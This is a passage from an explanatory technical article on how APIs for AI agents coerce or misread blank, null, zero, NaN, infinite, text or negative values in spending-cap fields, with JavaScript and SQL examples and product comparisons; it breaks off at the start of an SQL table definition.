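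The idea that software should tolerate imperfect input predates the web. In 1980, Jon Postel wrote in the specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, that programs should "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers call this the robustness principle, or Postel's law. The engineering blog post *Postel's Law Is a Liability at the Tool Boundary* (tianpan.co) credits it with much of the web's success, because browsers displayed badly written pages instead of refusing them.

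For agents, the case for converting malformed values is mostly practical. Every rejected call means another request to the model, which takes time and money, and an agent may give up after a few attempts. The person who asked the agent to read pull request 5812 gains nothing from learning that the number had quotation marks around it. Rejecting the call may also fail to fix the error. If the client adds the quotation marks, as yashhzd's report suggests, the model may have written the number correctly. It could then write the same number after every rejection, and the client would add the quotation marks again.

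The critics start with internet protocols, the original setting of Postel's principle. According to tianpan.co, RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a later document in the series that contains the internet's technical standards, argues that tolerance harms protocols over time. Once programs accept a deviation, other programs come to depend on it, and it becomes part of the standard in practice. Developers then have to reproduce each other's mistakes, and protocols become harder to change. The post connects this with Hyrum's law, which says that with enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour of a system, promised or not. Agents make so many calls that an accidental tolerance could quickly become hard to withdraw.

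A developer who turns on Pydantic's *strict mode* in an existing application has to deal with inputs that the library had been silently converting. The developer may not know how many there are until they start causing errors.

tianpan.co also argues that tolerance makes agents sloppier. An agent works with its earlier calls in view, so a malformed call that succeeded becomes an example to imitate, and a model that gets away with a careless amount may be careless with an account number next. The post calls the tool's response a "training signal", which is a little misleading. The model itself doesn't change during a task, and whatever it picks up from its earlier calls normally goes no further than the conversation. The effect is plausible, since models do tend to continue patterns in their input, but the post offers no measurements of it.

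The argument from hidden errors is stronger because it does not depend on how models learn. Suppose an API expects an amount in whole cents and the agent sends "1,050.00". A tolerant server might remove the comma, multiply by 100 and correctly pay 1,050 dollars. The same server might later receive "1.050,00", the usual way to write that sum in much of Europe, and pay 1.05 dollars without reporting an error. According to tianpan.co, confusing dollars with cents produces a figure that looks believable on its own, so a person reading the log may not notice the mistake either.

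Conversions can also destroy data. In *Parameter Type Coercion Ignores str Type Annotations*, a FastMCP user reported that a long identifier had reached a text field in a tool as "3.4e+40", which is scientific notation for a very large number. The user believed that some step had treated the identifier as a number because it began with digits, then turned it back into text, losing most of its characters. The fault may have been in the client. Wherever it occurred, the type check could not have caught it, because the damaged value was still text.

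tianpan.co's *Be Strict in What Your Tools Accept* (2026) also objects that coercion permanently removes validation errors, which are useful for monitoring because they rise when a provider changes a model without notice or when somebody rewrites a prompt and buries the schema. This is true only of silent coercion. A server can convert the string "5812" to a number and log the conversion, which preserves the measurement and lets the call proceed, but the model gets no feedback about the error.

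### Error messages that reach the model

Rejecting a bad call helps an agent only if the agent finds out why, and for some time it often didn't. The Model Context Protocol's guidance used to classify "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, so a blank `cap` could reasonably count as either. The choice mattered because client software commonly handled protocol errors without showing them to the model. *Errors*, part of the documentation for the protocol's TypeScript software development kit, still describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees".

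*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed in August 2025 that the Model Context Protocol treat every validation failure in a tool's arguments as a tool execution error. The protocol's maintainers accepted the change, and it has been in the specification since the November 2025 version. When a value has the wrong form or is out of range, the server now reports the problem in the tool's result, flagged as an error, and the client should pass the message to the model. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, but according to the specification, models are less likely to recover from them.

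GitHub's server followed later. Until May 2026, when an agent sent a number where the server expected text, the server returned an error code that the agent could not see. *fix* (blackwell-systems, 2026) proposed returning a readable message instead, and a maintainer merged a version of the change a few days later. A server that rejects a call without giving the model a reason has the drawbacks of strictness and almost none of the benefits, so some of the pressure to accept malformed input may have come from failures that a proper message would have resolved.

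The benefit of such error messages is less certain than their supporters suggest. fredericbarthelet expected the change to improve the task completion rate significantly, but the proposal supports this with an example rather than figures. In that example, a user asked the coding agent Cursor for a flight and gave only a day and month. Cursor typically chose a date in 2024 and then sent the same request three times, because nothing told it what was wrong. tianpan.co claims that second attempts succeed much more often when a program returns the error to the model, but it gives no figures either.

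The flight example is also a favourable one because the error message gave the model the current date, which it did not have. A message that `cap` must be a number adds much less, since that requirement was already in the schema given to the model. It may still help, because a model can miss part of a long schema but respond to an error about one field, though there is no reason to assume the benefit would be as large.

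tianpan.co recommends that error messages name the field, the rule it broke and the value that arrived. For the payment API, the message might read "`cap` must be a number of dollars from 0 to 50; received an empty string." If the message were only "invalid input", the agent would have to guess which of three fields was wrong.

Granados describes a demonstration that compares two versions of a bank's `transfer_funds` tool, using the same model and prompt for both. One version states its rules only in the tool's description, and the other has a strict schema. In the strict version, FastMCP checks the arguments before the ledger program runs, and the agent uses the returned error to repair its call. The schema therefore lets the agent fix the call without touching the ledger. Neither version records an illegal transfer, so the ledger's safety in this demonstration doesn't depend on the strict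 schema.

### Converting only plain numerals

A compromise would be to convert text that can only mean one number, reject everything else, and allow no conversion in fields that set a limit. Pydantic already does something like the first part. Its developers planned version 2 on the principle that lax mode should convert a value only if it has a single, intuitive representation in the required type and the conversion loses no data. Text fields are an exception and follow a separate rule.

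The first part handles the values in the number table well. "50" converts, while the empty string, the space, null, "fifty", "false" and the empty list all produce errors. A missing field is still a separate case. The first part also solves the problem with pull request 5812. One of yashhzd's suggested fixes puts essentially the same rule in the schema, so that the field accepts either a number or text consisting only of one or more digits. An agent can read that rule, and the server does not have to convert a value without the agent's knowledge before the value passes the check.

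It is hard to define which numeric strings are unambiguous. Pydantic's lax mode accepts "1e3" as a thousand, ignores underscores between digits, and reads "inf" as infinity, which would not restrict spending if used as a limit. One decoder for the Go language infers a number's base from its prefix, so "010" becomes 8. Decimals are even more ambiguous, because "1.050" is slightly more than one in British notation but 1,050 in German notation. Amounts of money are therefore reliably unambiguous only if the API uses whole cents and accepts only digits, with no leading zero in a multi-digit number.

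The ban on conversion in limit fields is still useful when the API converts only plain numerals, even though a blank can no longer become a zero. Developers tend to share conversion code between fields, and someone may later loosen it to handle issue numbers without thinking about caps. Mistakes in a limit are also harder to notice than mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the shared code starts removing commas, and the agent copies the owner's limit as "30,00". The `cap` becomes 3,000. Because the effective cap is the smaller of 50 and 3,000, the API allows payments of up to 50 dollars instead of 30, and nobody sees an error. If a pull request number were wrong, the agent would probably notice that it was reading about the wrong change.

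The same reasoning applies to `amount`. The API compares it with a limit, so a wrong amount under 50 dollars passes the check. A sensible payment API would be strict about both fields and lenient only about things like a page number in a list of past payments.

Strict validation can cause two problems here. First, if some clients put every number in quotation marks, their users could never send an amount. The API's owner would have to get those clients fixed or define the field as text containing only digits and validate it that way, which is more reliable than a general-purpose conversion. Second, an agent told that its blank `cap` is invalid may correct the call by leaving the field out, and the API will then accept a 40-dollar payment that the owner's 30-dollar instruction should have stopped. The stored cap of 50 still applies, so the harm is small, but an instruction that matters to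 the owner is safer as a stored setting than as a field the agent has to remember to include.

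## When a missing or blank limit is read as no limit

### Five states of a cap field

A `cap` field can contain a positive number, zero, null or an empty string, or it can be missing. Only the positive number has one obvious meaning. Any of the others could mean that the owner wants to block every payment, use the default, leave an existing limit unchanged or remove the limit.

| State of the field | What the owner could mean |
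|---|---|
| `"cap": 30` | allow up to 30 dollars |
| `"cap": 0` | block every payment, or remove the limit |
| `"cap": null` | remove the limit, use the default, or leave it unchanged |
| `"cap": ""` | leave the limit unchanged, use the default, or remove it |
| no `cap` field | use the default, or leave the limit unchanged |

The kind of request rules out some of these meanings. In a request to pay an invoice, "use the default" and "leave unchanged" both lead to the stored cap of 50 dollars, and the agent has no right to ask for the cap's removal. In a request to change the account's settings, the three meanings have different results. Suppose new accounts start with a default cap of 500 dollars and the owner has lowered it to 50. Leaving the cap unchanged keeps it at 50, going back to the default raises it to 500, and removing it exposes the whole balance of 10,000 dollars.

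The empty string is the hardest state to interpret because it may not reflect a decision. An owner may send one by changing another setting and leaving the cap box blank, or by deleting the "50" to remove the limit. No conversion rule can separate these cases, because the two requests are identical.

### How a blank cap pays a 4,000-dollar invoice

Suppose the payment API checks payments with the JavaScript code below. To keep the example short, assume the owner has stored the 50-dollar cap on single payments but no daily cap.

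```javascript
let limit = account.storedCap;        // 50

if ("cap" in request) {
  limit = Number(request.cap);        // "" becomes 0
}

if (limit !== 0 && request.amount > limit) {
  return refuse("The amount exceeds the limit.");
}

return pay(request.payee, request.amount);
```

The agent tries to pay the 4,000-dollar invoice. It has no special limit to pass on, so it fills the optional `cap` field with an empty string. Because the field is present, the code converts the string to the number 0, which replaces the stored limit of 50. The code refuses a payment only if the limit is not 0 and the amount exceeds it, so it never checks the 4,000 dollars against a limit. The API pays the invoice without raising an error, leaving 6,000 dollars in the account.

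A developer could test this code and miss the problem, because the code correctly handles the cases that the field's description suggests. If a request has no `cap`, the API pays 40 dollars and refuses to pay 4,000. If the `cap` is 30, it refuses to pay 40.

The failure needs three errors:

1. **Coercion.** The code turns a blank into the number 0.
2. **Replacement of the stored cap.** The request's `cap` takes the place of the owner's, although it should only be able to lower it.
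3. **Zero as "unlimited".** The check treats a limit of 0 as no limit.

The table shows what happens to the $4,000 payment if the developer makes only one repair. Its columns are four values the agent might send as `cap`.

| Single repair | `""` | `null` | `0` | `5000` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | pays | pays | pays | pays |
| reject a `cap` that is not a number | refuses | refuses | pays | pays |
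| use the smaller of the two caps | pays | pays | pays | refuses |
| compare the amount with the stored cap as well | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| compare even when the limit is 0 | refuses | refuses | refuses | pays |

Taking the smaller of the two caps, which is how the API is supposed to calculate the effective cap, does not fix the problem of a blank limit. The smaller of 50 and 0 is 0, which the code still treats as no limit. The formula works only if the code treats 0 as an ordinary number or handles "unlimited" before it takes the minimum.

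Three of the repairs stop a blank value, but only the separate comparison with the stored cap stops all four values. Even that repair is incomplete, because if the owner wanted a limit of 30 dollars and the agent sent a blank, the API would still pay up to 50 dollars. Comparing even when the limit is 0 is too strict, because a blank `cap` then also blocks the 40-dollar invoice.

### Sentinel values

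A sentinel value is an ordinary value with a special meaning, such as 0 for "unlimited". People who haven't read the documentation, and code that doesn't handle the special case, will still interpret the value in its ordinary sense.

Sometimes a value comes to mean "no limit" apparently without anybody choosing that meaning. LiteLLM, an open-source proxy that sends requests to different AI providers, can limit how much its users spend with each provider. In an April 2025 version of its code, the check begins `if config.max_budget and current_spend >= config.max_budget`. Python treats 0 as false in a condition, so when the budget is 0, the code skips the comparison and the provider stays available. The example at the top of the file sets a budget of a trillionth of a dollar, which does work as a limit.

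That code handles a null budget differently, skipping the provider without adding its model to the list of usable ones. A provider with a budget of 0 would therefore have no limit, while a provider with a null budget would get no requests, roughly the reverse of what most people would guess. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes different rules for other budgets in the same product. A `max_budget` of 0 for the whole proxy means 0 dollars, and a user's key has a null budget by default, which LiteLLM does not check.

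Programmers commonly use a value as its own condition as a shortcut. Bob (2026), in *The Truthiness Trap*, found this in several parts of the server for gptme, an agent program, where `if not req_json` was supposed to reject bad requests. It rejected empty ones but let through lists, text and bare numbers, which crashed later code. The check tested whether the value counted as true, when it should have tested the value's type. A crash is a better outcome than an unlimited payment, but the mistake is similar.

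A sentinel that can't be a real limit is safer. Wirex's *Card Limits* uses −1 for "no limit" on a payment card. None of the blanks discussed so far converts to −1, and an owner who wants to block a card is unlikely to type it. If a programmer forgets that −1 means "no limit", the code refuses a payment of 4,000 because it exceeds −1, so someone will probably notice. Wirex also returns an error when a request to set the limit leaves out the value. But code that takes the smaller of two limits before checking for the sentinel still has the earlier bug, because the smaller of 50 and −1 is −1, which the code then reads as no limit.

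### Fallback operators

JavaScript programmers often supply a default with one of two operators, which choose a second value when the first is unsuitable. The older one, `||`, does this whenever the first value is missing, null, false, 0, NaN or an empty string. The newer one, `??`, does it only when the first is missing or null. *Nullish coalescing*, an article from the V8 JavaScript engine project, explains that the newer operator exists because the older one so often overwrote legitimate values. In its example, a feature is on by default, and a user who turns it off gets it anyway because `enabled || true` is always true.

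JavaScript also lets a programmer write a default into an assignment, which applies only when the field is missing. With a stored cap of 50 as the fallback, the three methods give these results:

| `cap` in the request | Older operator | Newer operator | Default in an assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `30` | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| `0` | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| `null` | 50 | 50 | null |
| `""` | 50 | `""` | `""` |
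| missing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the owner sends 0 to block a payment, the older operator (`||`) replaces it with the stored cap of 50, and the API pays a 40-dollar invoice. The newer operator (`??`) keeps the 0, as the V8 team intended. For a blank, though, the older operator is safer because it replaces the empty string with the stored cap. The newer operator passes the empty string to the next step, and if that is `Number()`, the result is 0.

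A change that is correct by itself can disable a working cap because of a convention elsewhere in the code. Suppose the payment API calculated its limit as `Number(request.cap || 50)`. With a blank `cap`, it would default to 50 and refuse the 4,000-dollar invoice. A developer who notices that the code ignores an explicit 0 might replace `||` with `??`. If the check still treats 0 as "unlimited", both the explicit 0 and the blank now remove the limit.

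### Updates in which null deletes a setting

A null value can also permanently remove a stored cap. Many APIs accept partial updates, which list only the settings to change. *JSON Merge Patch* (RFC 7396; Hoffman and Snell, 2014) defines a standard format for these updates. The server adds or replaces fields that have ordinary values, deletes fields set to null from the stored document, and leaves unmentioned fields unchanged.

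For example, the owner's stored settings might be:

```json
{"payment_cap": 50, "daily_cap": 200}
```

An update of `{"daily_cap": 300}` raises the daily cap and leaves the cap on single payments unchanged. An update of `{"daily_cap": 300, "payment_cap": null}` also deletes the cap on single payments. The owner might well send the second while intending the first, because a lot of software writes null for any box left empty. The effect then depends on how the API treats an account with no stored cap.

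The format also can't change part of a list, so if the service keeps all of an account's caps in one list, an update with an empty list erases every cap. An update that isn't a JSON object replaces the entire document, so an update that consists only of null replaces all the settings with null.

The standard needs some way to express deletion, so none of this is a flaw in it. Hoffman and Snell warn that the format suits documents that don't use explicit nulls. They also leave the server to decide whether a change is appropriate and whether the caller may make it, so a server can refuse to delete a cap and still comply with the format.

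The opposite rule, in which null means "leave unchanged", also causes trouble. LiteLLM's server used to drop every null from an update to a team's settings, so administrators could not remove a budget by sending null. LiteLLM's *Allow setting null for max_budget, rpm_limit, tpm_limit when updating values* fixed this by dropping only the fields that the request had left out. Null now clears a budget, as intended, but a client that had always sent null for empty form fields would start deleting budgets after the upgrade.

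Unify's API for AI assistants handles the same operation more carefully. The monthly cap is a required field that accepts a number or null, and null removes the limit. The caller can't remove the limit by leaving the field out, although software that fills in missing values with null still could. The response includes an `effective_limit`, so the caller can see what the change did.

### Blank filters and amounts read as "all"

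Limits on scope fail in much the same way as limits on money. A filter sets which records an operation applies to, and many programs treat a missing filter as matching every record. That is reasonable for a search, where a user who leaves the box empty usually wants to see everything, but much less reasonable for a deletion.

Prisma's *Null and undefined* explains that in Prisma, a JavaScript database library, a request to delete the users whose `id` is `undefined` (JavaScript's marker for a missing value) would delete all users. Prisma offers a stricter mode in which the request causes an error and programmers have to write `Prisma.skip` to leave out a field. TypeORM, a similar library, ignores null and `undefined` in search conditions by default, so a search for posts with a null text returns every post. TypeORM's *Null and undefined handling* recommends making both values raise an error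 and warns that the current behaviour will change.

*Have you ever accidentally delete all the table data with prisma* describes how a developer lost a table this way. The code deleted the child records that matched a parent's email address, and it worked for a long time. Then one parent's address was `undefined`, and the code deleted every child record. The team blamed hackers and its hosting provider before finding the cause. The team was using TypeScript, but its type checks evidently did not catch the missing address.

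The payment API could have the same problem with refunds. If `amount` is optional and leaving it out means "refund the whole payment", a blank amount on a 4,000-dollar sale refunds 4,000 dollars. A cap on refunds would help only if the API worked out the full amount before checking it. When the blank field is a filter, there may be no number to cap. For example, an agent that cancels scheduled payments with a blank `payee` might cancel the payments to every payee.

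A valid limit can also go unenforced when the record of past spending is missing. LiteLLM compares its global budget with a spending total that it loads from a database. If no database is connected, there is no total, so LiteLLM skips the check and keeps serving requests past the limit. It logs a single warning at startup.

### How spending limits work in real products

Services that offer spending limits use incompatible conventions for blank and zero values. In clawddesk's *Budget Caps*, the documentation for a program that runs agents on a laptop, a blank or 0 means no cap. The program applies this rule in the code that looks up the settings. The function that compares spending with the cap would block every call if it received an actual 0. This design is sound because calls are blocked if a programmer forgets to handle the special meaning of 0, but the owner still can't stop an agent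 by setting its cap to 0.

FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)* describes a wallet for AI agents in which setting the monthly limit to 0 turns the limit off. Payments over the limit need a person's approval, so an owner who wants to approve every payment might enter 0. The limit would then trigger no approval requests.

Documentation from Lithic, which lets businesses issue payment cards, shows how hard it is to keep the meaning of a 0 limit consistent. Lithic's *Card and Account Limit Doc Improvements* (2022) said that 0 meant effectively no limit on cards and accounts, and that only a limit of 1 or more would cause a refusal. *Changes to Account Spend Limits* (2025) then announced that a limit of 0 on accounts, which Lithic had been enforcing, would mean no limit from 18 March 2025. Lithic's undated documentation page *Spend Limits* describes a daily or monthly account limit of 0 as enforced,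 which was the rule just before that change, but a lifetime limit of 0 as disabled.

A business that reads only one of these pages could easily get it wrong. The 2025 announcement also told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that their existing limits would stay the same. It doesn't address customers who had set an account's limit to 0 to block it, and for them, keeping the 0 while changing its meaning would remove the block.

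Some services use null to mean no limit. GopherHole's *Spending Limits*, which covers agents that pay other agents, defines null as unlimited for the daily, weekly and per-request caps. Agents have no limits until somebody sets them. Null is better than 0 because it leaves 0 free to mean zero dollars, but a blank field still becomes unlimited if the client sends it as null. GopherHole's command-line program avoids this by having the owner type "unlimited".

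In the forum thread *Billing*, a user of the coding agent Cursor reported being unable to set the on-demand spending limit to 0 or disable it. The reply explained that Cursor rejects 0 on purpose, because it could mean either "block everything" or "remove the limit". The dashboard offers Fixed, Unlimited and Disabled instead. The report somewhat supports this decision, since the user asked for a strict ban on spending and a way to remove the cap as if they were nearly the same request. Cursor hasn't done the same for additional usage, a separate kind of paid usage. Its *Spend limits* tells users to leave that limit unset if they want no cap.

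Other services also make "no limit" a separate choice. Anthropic has a "Set to unlimited" option next to the monthly limit for extra usage of its Claude plans. Cloudflare's *Spending Limit*, part of the API for its gateway to AI models, has a true-or-false field called `enabled` that is separate from the amount, and it uses different requests to set and delete the limit. The amount doesn't have to show whether the limit is on. Cloudflare's types still allow `enabled` to be true with a null amount, and its reference page gives no rule for that combination.

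When a limit is missing, a low default or another limit can also apply. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* applies a limit of $500 a day to new cards if the customer sets none. Where limits overlap, the most restrictive one applies, and Stripe adds a limit of $10,000 per purchase that customers can't configure themselves. Canopy's *Add card* accepts null or a whole number of at least 1, so a blank converted to 0 would cause an error. If the caller gives no limit, any limit on the issuer's account still applies. Wise's *Spend Limits* requires a value between 0 and a maximum, so no number can mean "unlimited".

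The table compares how each product treats 0, the value a blank is most likely to become. A dash marks a case the cited documentation does not cover.

| Product | A limit of 0 | Documented way to have no limit |
|---|---|---|
| clawddesk | no limit | enter 0 or leave blank |
| FluxaPay | no limit | enter 0 |
| Lithic, cards | no limit | enter 0 |
| LiteLLM, whole proxy | no spending | – |
| GopherHole | – | null, or delete the limits |
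| Unify | – | null |
| Wirex | – | −1 |
| Cursor, on-demand | error | choose "Unlimited" |
| Cloudflare | – | delete the limit |
| Canopy | error | none if the issuer has a limit |
| Wise | ordinary value | none |
| Stripe | – | ask support to disable the defaults |

Most of these limits are account settings, so an agent can't remove them by leaving a field blank in a payment request. It would need access to the settings, which is becoming a realistic possibility. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, customers with the right access can ask an agent to create payment cards through Stripe's MCP server. The same agent may also fill in the spending limit, or leave it blank.

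### Convenience and its cost

There are decent reasons to let 0 or a blank mean "no limit". The service needs only one number to store the setting, and an owner can remove a limit by clearing a box. When a service adds caps to an existing product, older accounts have no value in the new field, and their payments have to keep working. Lithic made its 2025 change partly because customers who had never set a limit were subject to defaults of $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month, and some cardholders had purchases declined unexpectedly. The change also made account limits work like card limits.

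When a service reads 0 as no limit, an owner who enters 0 to block an agent removes the limit instead. clawddesk's list of common questions includes one from a user who did this and found that the agent kept running. The recommended way to pause an agent is to allow it one request per time window, which still lets one request through each time the window resets. The meaning of 0 also varies between products, so an owner who learns how one service treats it may wrongly assume that another does the same.

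The two possible mistakes also differ in how soon anyone notices them. If 0 blocks payments when somebody wanted no limit, the next invoice fails and the owner investigates. But if 0 removes the limit when somebody wanted to block payments, everything appears to work until the bill arrives, and it can be large. In the forum thread *On demand usage*, a user asked whether Cursor would really allow 5,000 dollars of usage in a month on the unlimited setting, and was told that it would, with no hidden cap.

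Stripe's default shows that a service can keep most of the convenience without this risk. A customer can create a working card without setting a limit, and if the customer or their agent forgot to set one, they can charge only about 500 dollars a day to it. Some legitimate purchases will be declined, as happened at Lithic, but the card's owner then has an obvious reason to set a proper limit.

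## Malformed numbers that pass a limit check

In the blank-cap example, the API paid the 4,000-dollar invoice because its code skipped the comparison when the limit was 0. A comparison that runs on every payment can also let the invoice through. Suppose the developer drops the special meaning of 0 and uses a single rule, "refuse if the amount is greater than the limit":

```javascript
const limit = Number(request.cap);

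if (request.amount > limit) {
  return refuse("The amount exceeds the limit.");
}

return pay(request.payee, request.amount);
```

A blank `cap` is now harmless. `Number` turns it into 0, 4,000 is greater than 0, and the API refuses. Other malformed values still get past the check. (The code leaves out the owner's stored cap for the moment.)

### Limits that are not numbers

If the agent writes the limit as "fifty", `Number` converts it to NaN, as it does a missing value. TC39's *Abstract Operations*, part of the JavaScript standard, requires this conversion. JavaScript then evaluates `4000 > NaN` as false. The code refuses a payment only if the comparison is true, so it pays the 4,000 dollars.

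Other languages share this behavior with JavaScript because NaN comes from IEEE 754, the floating-point standard most software uses to represent numbers with fractions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) explains in its secure-coding guidance for Python that NaN has no place in the order of numbers. Any test of whether a number is larger or smaller than NaN is false, and NaN doesn't equal itself.

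The developer would probably notice the missing-field problem quickly, because most requests have no `cap` and the first test with a large invoice would go through. The developer is more likely to miss a `cap` of "fifty" in testing, especially if the code handles missing fields separately.

In JavaScript, restoring the stored cap by taking the smaller of the two limits does not help, because `Math.min(50, NaN)` is NaN. A request that gives its limit as the word "fifty" therefore removes the owner's limit as well as its own. Python's `min(50, nan)` gives 50, but `min(nan, 50)` gives NaN, because Python keeps the first value unless a later one is smaller. Rust's `min` returns whichever argument is a number, so a developer who translates a working check from Rust into JavaScript can break it without changing its logic.

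Guards against NaN are easy to get wrong too. OpenSSF's examples of bad code include one test for whether a converted value equals the text "NaN" and another for whether it equals NaN itself. Both tests are always false, because the converted value is no longer text and NaN doesn't equal anything, even itself. JavaScript's `isNaN` function converts its argument to a number before testing it. Ben Nadel, a web developer, added an `isNaN` check to log a bug in which a numeric ID sometimes arrived as an empty string. The check logged nothing when the bug recurred, because `isNaN` had converted the empty string to 0.

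### Refusing bad payments or allowing only good ones

A more reliable repair is to reverse the rule, so that the API pays only if the amount is at most the limit:

```javascript
if (request.amount <= limit) {
  return pay(request.payee, request.amount);
}

return refuse("The amount is not within the limit.");
```

The two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers. If the limit is NaN, `4000 > NaN` and `4000 <= NaN` are both false. The original code pays when its comparison is false, whereas the new code rejects the payment. The new rule also rejects an amount that is NaN, which the old one lets through.

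In an OpenSSF example, this mistake makes an account appear to have money. A function meant to report whether a balance is positive returns false if the balance is 0 or less and true otherwise, so it returns true for a balance of "NaN".

The reversed rule can block legitimate payments. If the agent leaves out `cap` and the code doesn't fall back on the stored limit, the API rejects the 40-dollar invoice too. That is inconvenient, but the owner will find out the same day. The fix is also easy to undo by accident. A developer may write it as `if (!(amount <= limit))` followed by a refusal, and a colleague may later simplify the condition to `if (amount > limit)`, which looks equivalent but brings the bug back.

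### Numbers compared as text

The reversed rule gives no protection if both values are text. Suppose the API reads the owner's limit from a settings file as `"50"`, and the agent's client puts quotation marks around numbers, as some clients for GitHub's server did. The API then compares `"4000"` with `"50"`.

According to TC39, JavaScript compares two pieces of text character by character and stops at the first difference. "4" has a lower character code than "5", so "4000" comes before "50". `"4000" > "50"` is therefore false and `"4000" <= "50"` is true, so an invoice for "4000" passes a limit of "50" whether the rule rejects amounts above the limit or approves amounts at or below it.

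The same check refuses a payment of 6 dollars, because "6" comes after "50", and allows a payment of 100 dollars. A few tests with amounts near 50 may not reveal the problem, since "40" passes and "60" fails, as they should.

JavaScript compares values character by character only when both are text. If one is a number, it tries to convert the other to a number, as the reference article *Less than* explains, so `4000 > "50"` is true and the API refuses the request. Python, Go and Rust compare two pieces of text as JavaScript does, but Python raises an error when a program compares a number with text. A Java program that uses `>` on text won't compile.

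### Numerals too large to store

Most languages store numbers with fractions in 64 bits, which allows values up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. JavaScript converts anything much larger to infinity, so a `cap` of `1e999`, a 1 followed by 999 zeros, becomes an infinite limit. Every payment is within that limit, so both rules allow the invoice to be paid.

A draft of the JSON standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, prohibits infinity and NaN as numbers. This rule does not keep infinite values out of a program, because `1e999` is an ordinary JSON numeral that becomes infinite only when a program reads it. *JSON vs IETF JSON*, a post comparing versions of the format, quotes a passage that lets each program set its own range for numbers and warns that a number such as `1E400` may cause problems between systems.

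Python's standard JSON module accepts the bare words `NaN` and `Infinity` by default, even though the JSON standard bans them. A developer can supply a function to reject those words, but Python doesn't call it for `1e999`, which still becomes infinity.

Validation libraries also differ in how they handle NaN and infinity. Zod's ordinary number type rejects both. Pydantic accepts both unless the developer turns on an option that allows only finite numbers. Its tests, in Debian's *test_float.py*, confirm that it reads the text "nan" as NaN and an 800-digit numeral as infinity. Strict mode still accepts a value that is already NaN, because NaN has the right type.

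A range in the schema helps if it has an upper limit. In the tests, Pydantic rejects NaN for a field that must be less than a given number, but accepts infinity for a field that must only be greater than 0. The NaN check seems to have been added later, judging by the title of a change to Pydantic's core, CodSpeed's *Don't accept NaN in float and decimal constraints*.

An agent is unlikely to type `1e999` by accident, but it might write "Infinity" to mean "no special limit". JavaScript's `Number` converts that word to infinity. If the agent writes "infinity" with a lowercase "i", the result is NaN, and the original rule pays the invoice either way.

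JavaScript writes both NaN and infinity as `null` in JSON. If a JavaScript gateway receives a request with a `cap` of `1e999`, it reads the number as infinity. When it forwards its own copy of the request, it sends the API a null `cap`, which the API may treat as "no limit".

The table shows what happens to the $4,000 invoice in JavaScript under each rule, with and without taking the smaller of the stored and requested limits.

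| Requested limit | Refuse if amount > limit | Pay only if amount ≤ limit | Smaller limit, then refuse if greater | Smaller limit, then pay only if within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaN | pays | refuses | pays | refuses |
| `"50"`, with amount `"4000"` | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
| infinity | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |

`Math.min` fixes the text comparison only as a side effect of converting `"50"` to a number. The combination in the last column stops all three malformed limits, but it works only if the amount is a valid number in the right unit.

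### Negative amounts and the running total

Suppose the stationer sends a credit note for 4,000 dollars and the agent enters it as a payment of −4,000. That amount is below any sensible cap, so it passes both rules. The API then adds it to the day's total, which falls from 0 to −4,000.

The agent still can't pay a 4,000-dollar invoice in one go, because single payments are capped at 50 dollars. But it can now pay the invoice in 80 payments of 50 dollars on the same day, and the day's total will be back at 0 when it finishes.

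OpenSSF demonstrates the problem with a program that limits a package's total weight to 100 units. The test first fills the package to the limit. It then adds an item that weighs minus infinity, which the program accepts, and the total becomes minus infinity. The program then accepts an item with the largest weight Python can store, and the total doesn't change. Finally, an item with a weight of NaN turns the total into NaN.

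A single NaN can disable the payment API's daily cap in the same way. NaN plus any number is NaN, and a comparison between NaN and 200 is always false, so under the "refuse if greater" rule the daily cap no longer blocks any payment. The bank might reject the payment of NaN dollars, but this wouldn't help if the API had already updated the total. Under the reversed rule, the API would refuse every later payment until somebody reset the total, which is safer but could stop the firm's payments for a day.

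The corrected version of OpenSSF's program rejects NaN, infinite and negative weights before it compares anything. Programming languages help only a little with negative numbers, since −4,000 is a valid number. Go and Rust have unsigned types, which can't hold negative values, and their usual JSON decoders return an error for a negative number in such a field. An API that needs to record credit notes can give them a separate operation, so that the payment operation can reject every negative amount.

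### Values checked in one form and used in another

The comparison can be right and the payment still wrong if the code compares one version of the amount and pays another. Suppose the agent has a 40-dollar invoice and sends 4,000, meaning cents. The developer has allowed for this in the check, but not in the payment:

```javascript
const dollars = request.amount / 100;         // 40

if (dollars <= limit) {
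  return pay(request.payee, request.amount);  // pay() expects dollars
}
```

The check passes because 40 is less than 50, and the API pays 4,000 dollars. Each line looks reasonable on its own, particularly if `pay` is in another file. The reversed rule doesn't catch the error, because 40 is a valid number.

A unit mismatch between the limit and the amount has a similar effect. If the API stores the owner's $50 cap as 5,000 cents and the agent requests a payment of $4,000 in dollars, the code compares 4,000 with 5,000 and approves the payment. Somebody is much more likely to notice the opposite mismatch, with the cap in dollars and the amount in cents, because it blocks a legitimate $40 payment.

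No common language raises an error in these cases, because an ordinary number has no unit. A developer can define separate types for dollars and cents, and in languages such as Rust the compiler will reject code that passes one where the other belongs. F#, a less common language, has units of measure built in. Neither feature checks that the agent used the unit the API expected.

Two programs can also read the same text as different numbers. If the agent sends the amount `"4,000"`, JavaScript's `parseFloat` stops at the comma and returns 4. The check accepts 4 dollars, but the original text goes to a payment service that removes commas and pays 4,000. `Number` returns NaN for the same text, and Python's `float` raises an error.

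Programs can also differ in which value they use when a request repeats a field. If `amount` appears first as 40 and then as 4,000, JavaScript and Python keep 4,000, but some other JSON readers keep 40. A gateway could therefore check 40 and forward a request that the API reads as 4,000. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), one of two parallel JSON standards, recommends against repeated names, which the other standard allows. An agent would rarely produce such a request by mistake, but someone trying to get around the gateway might.

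### NULL in SQL

Many services store their limits in a database and check them there using SQL, the standard language for databases. SQL marks a missing value as NULL, which can let a payment through a limit check. Under the SQL standard, ISO/IEC 9075, a comparison with NULL evaluates to "unknown" rather than true or false. The effect of that result depends on which part of SQL uses it.

Suppose the API records each payment in a table with the limit that applied to it:

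```sql
CREATE TABLE payments (
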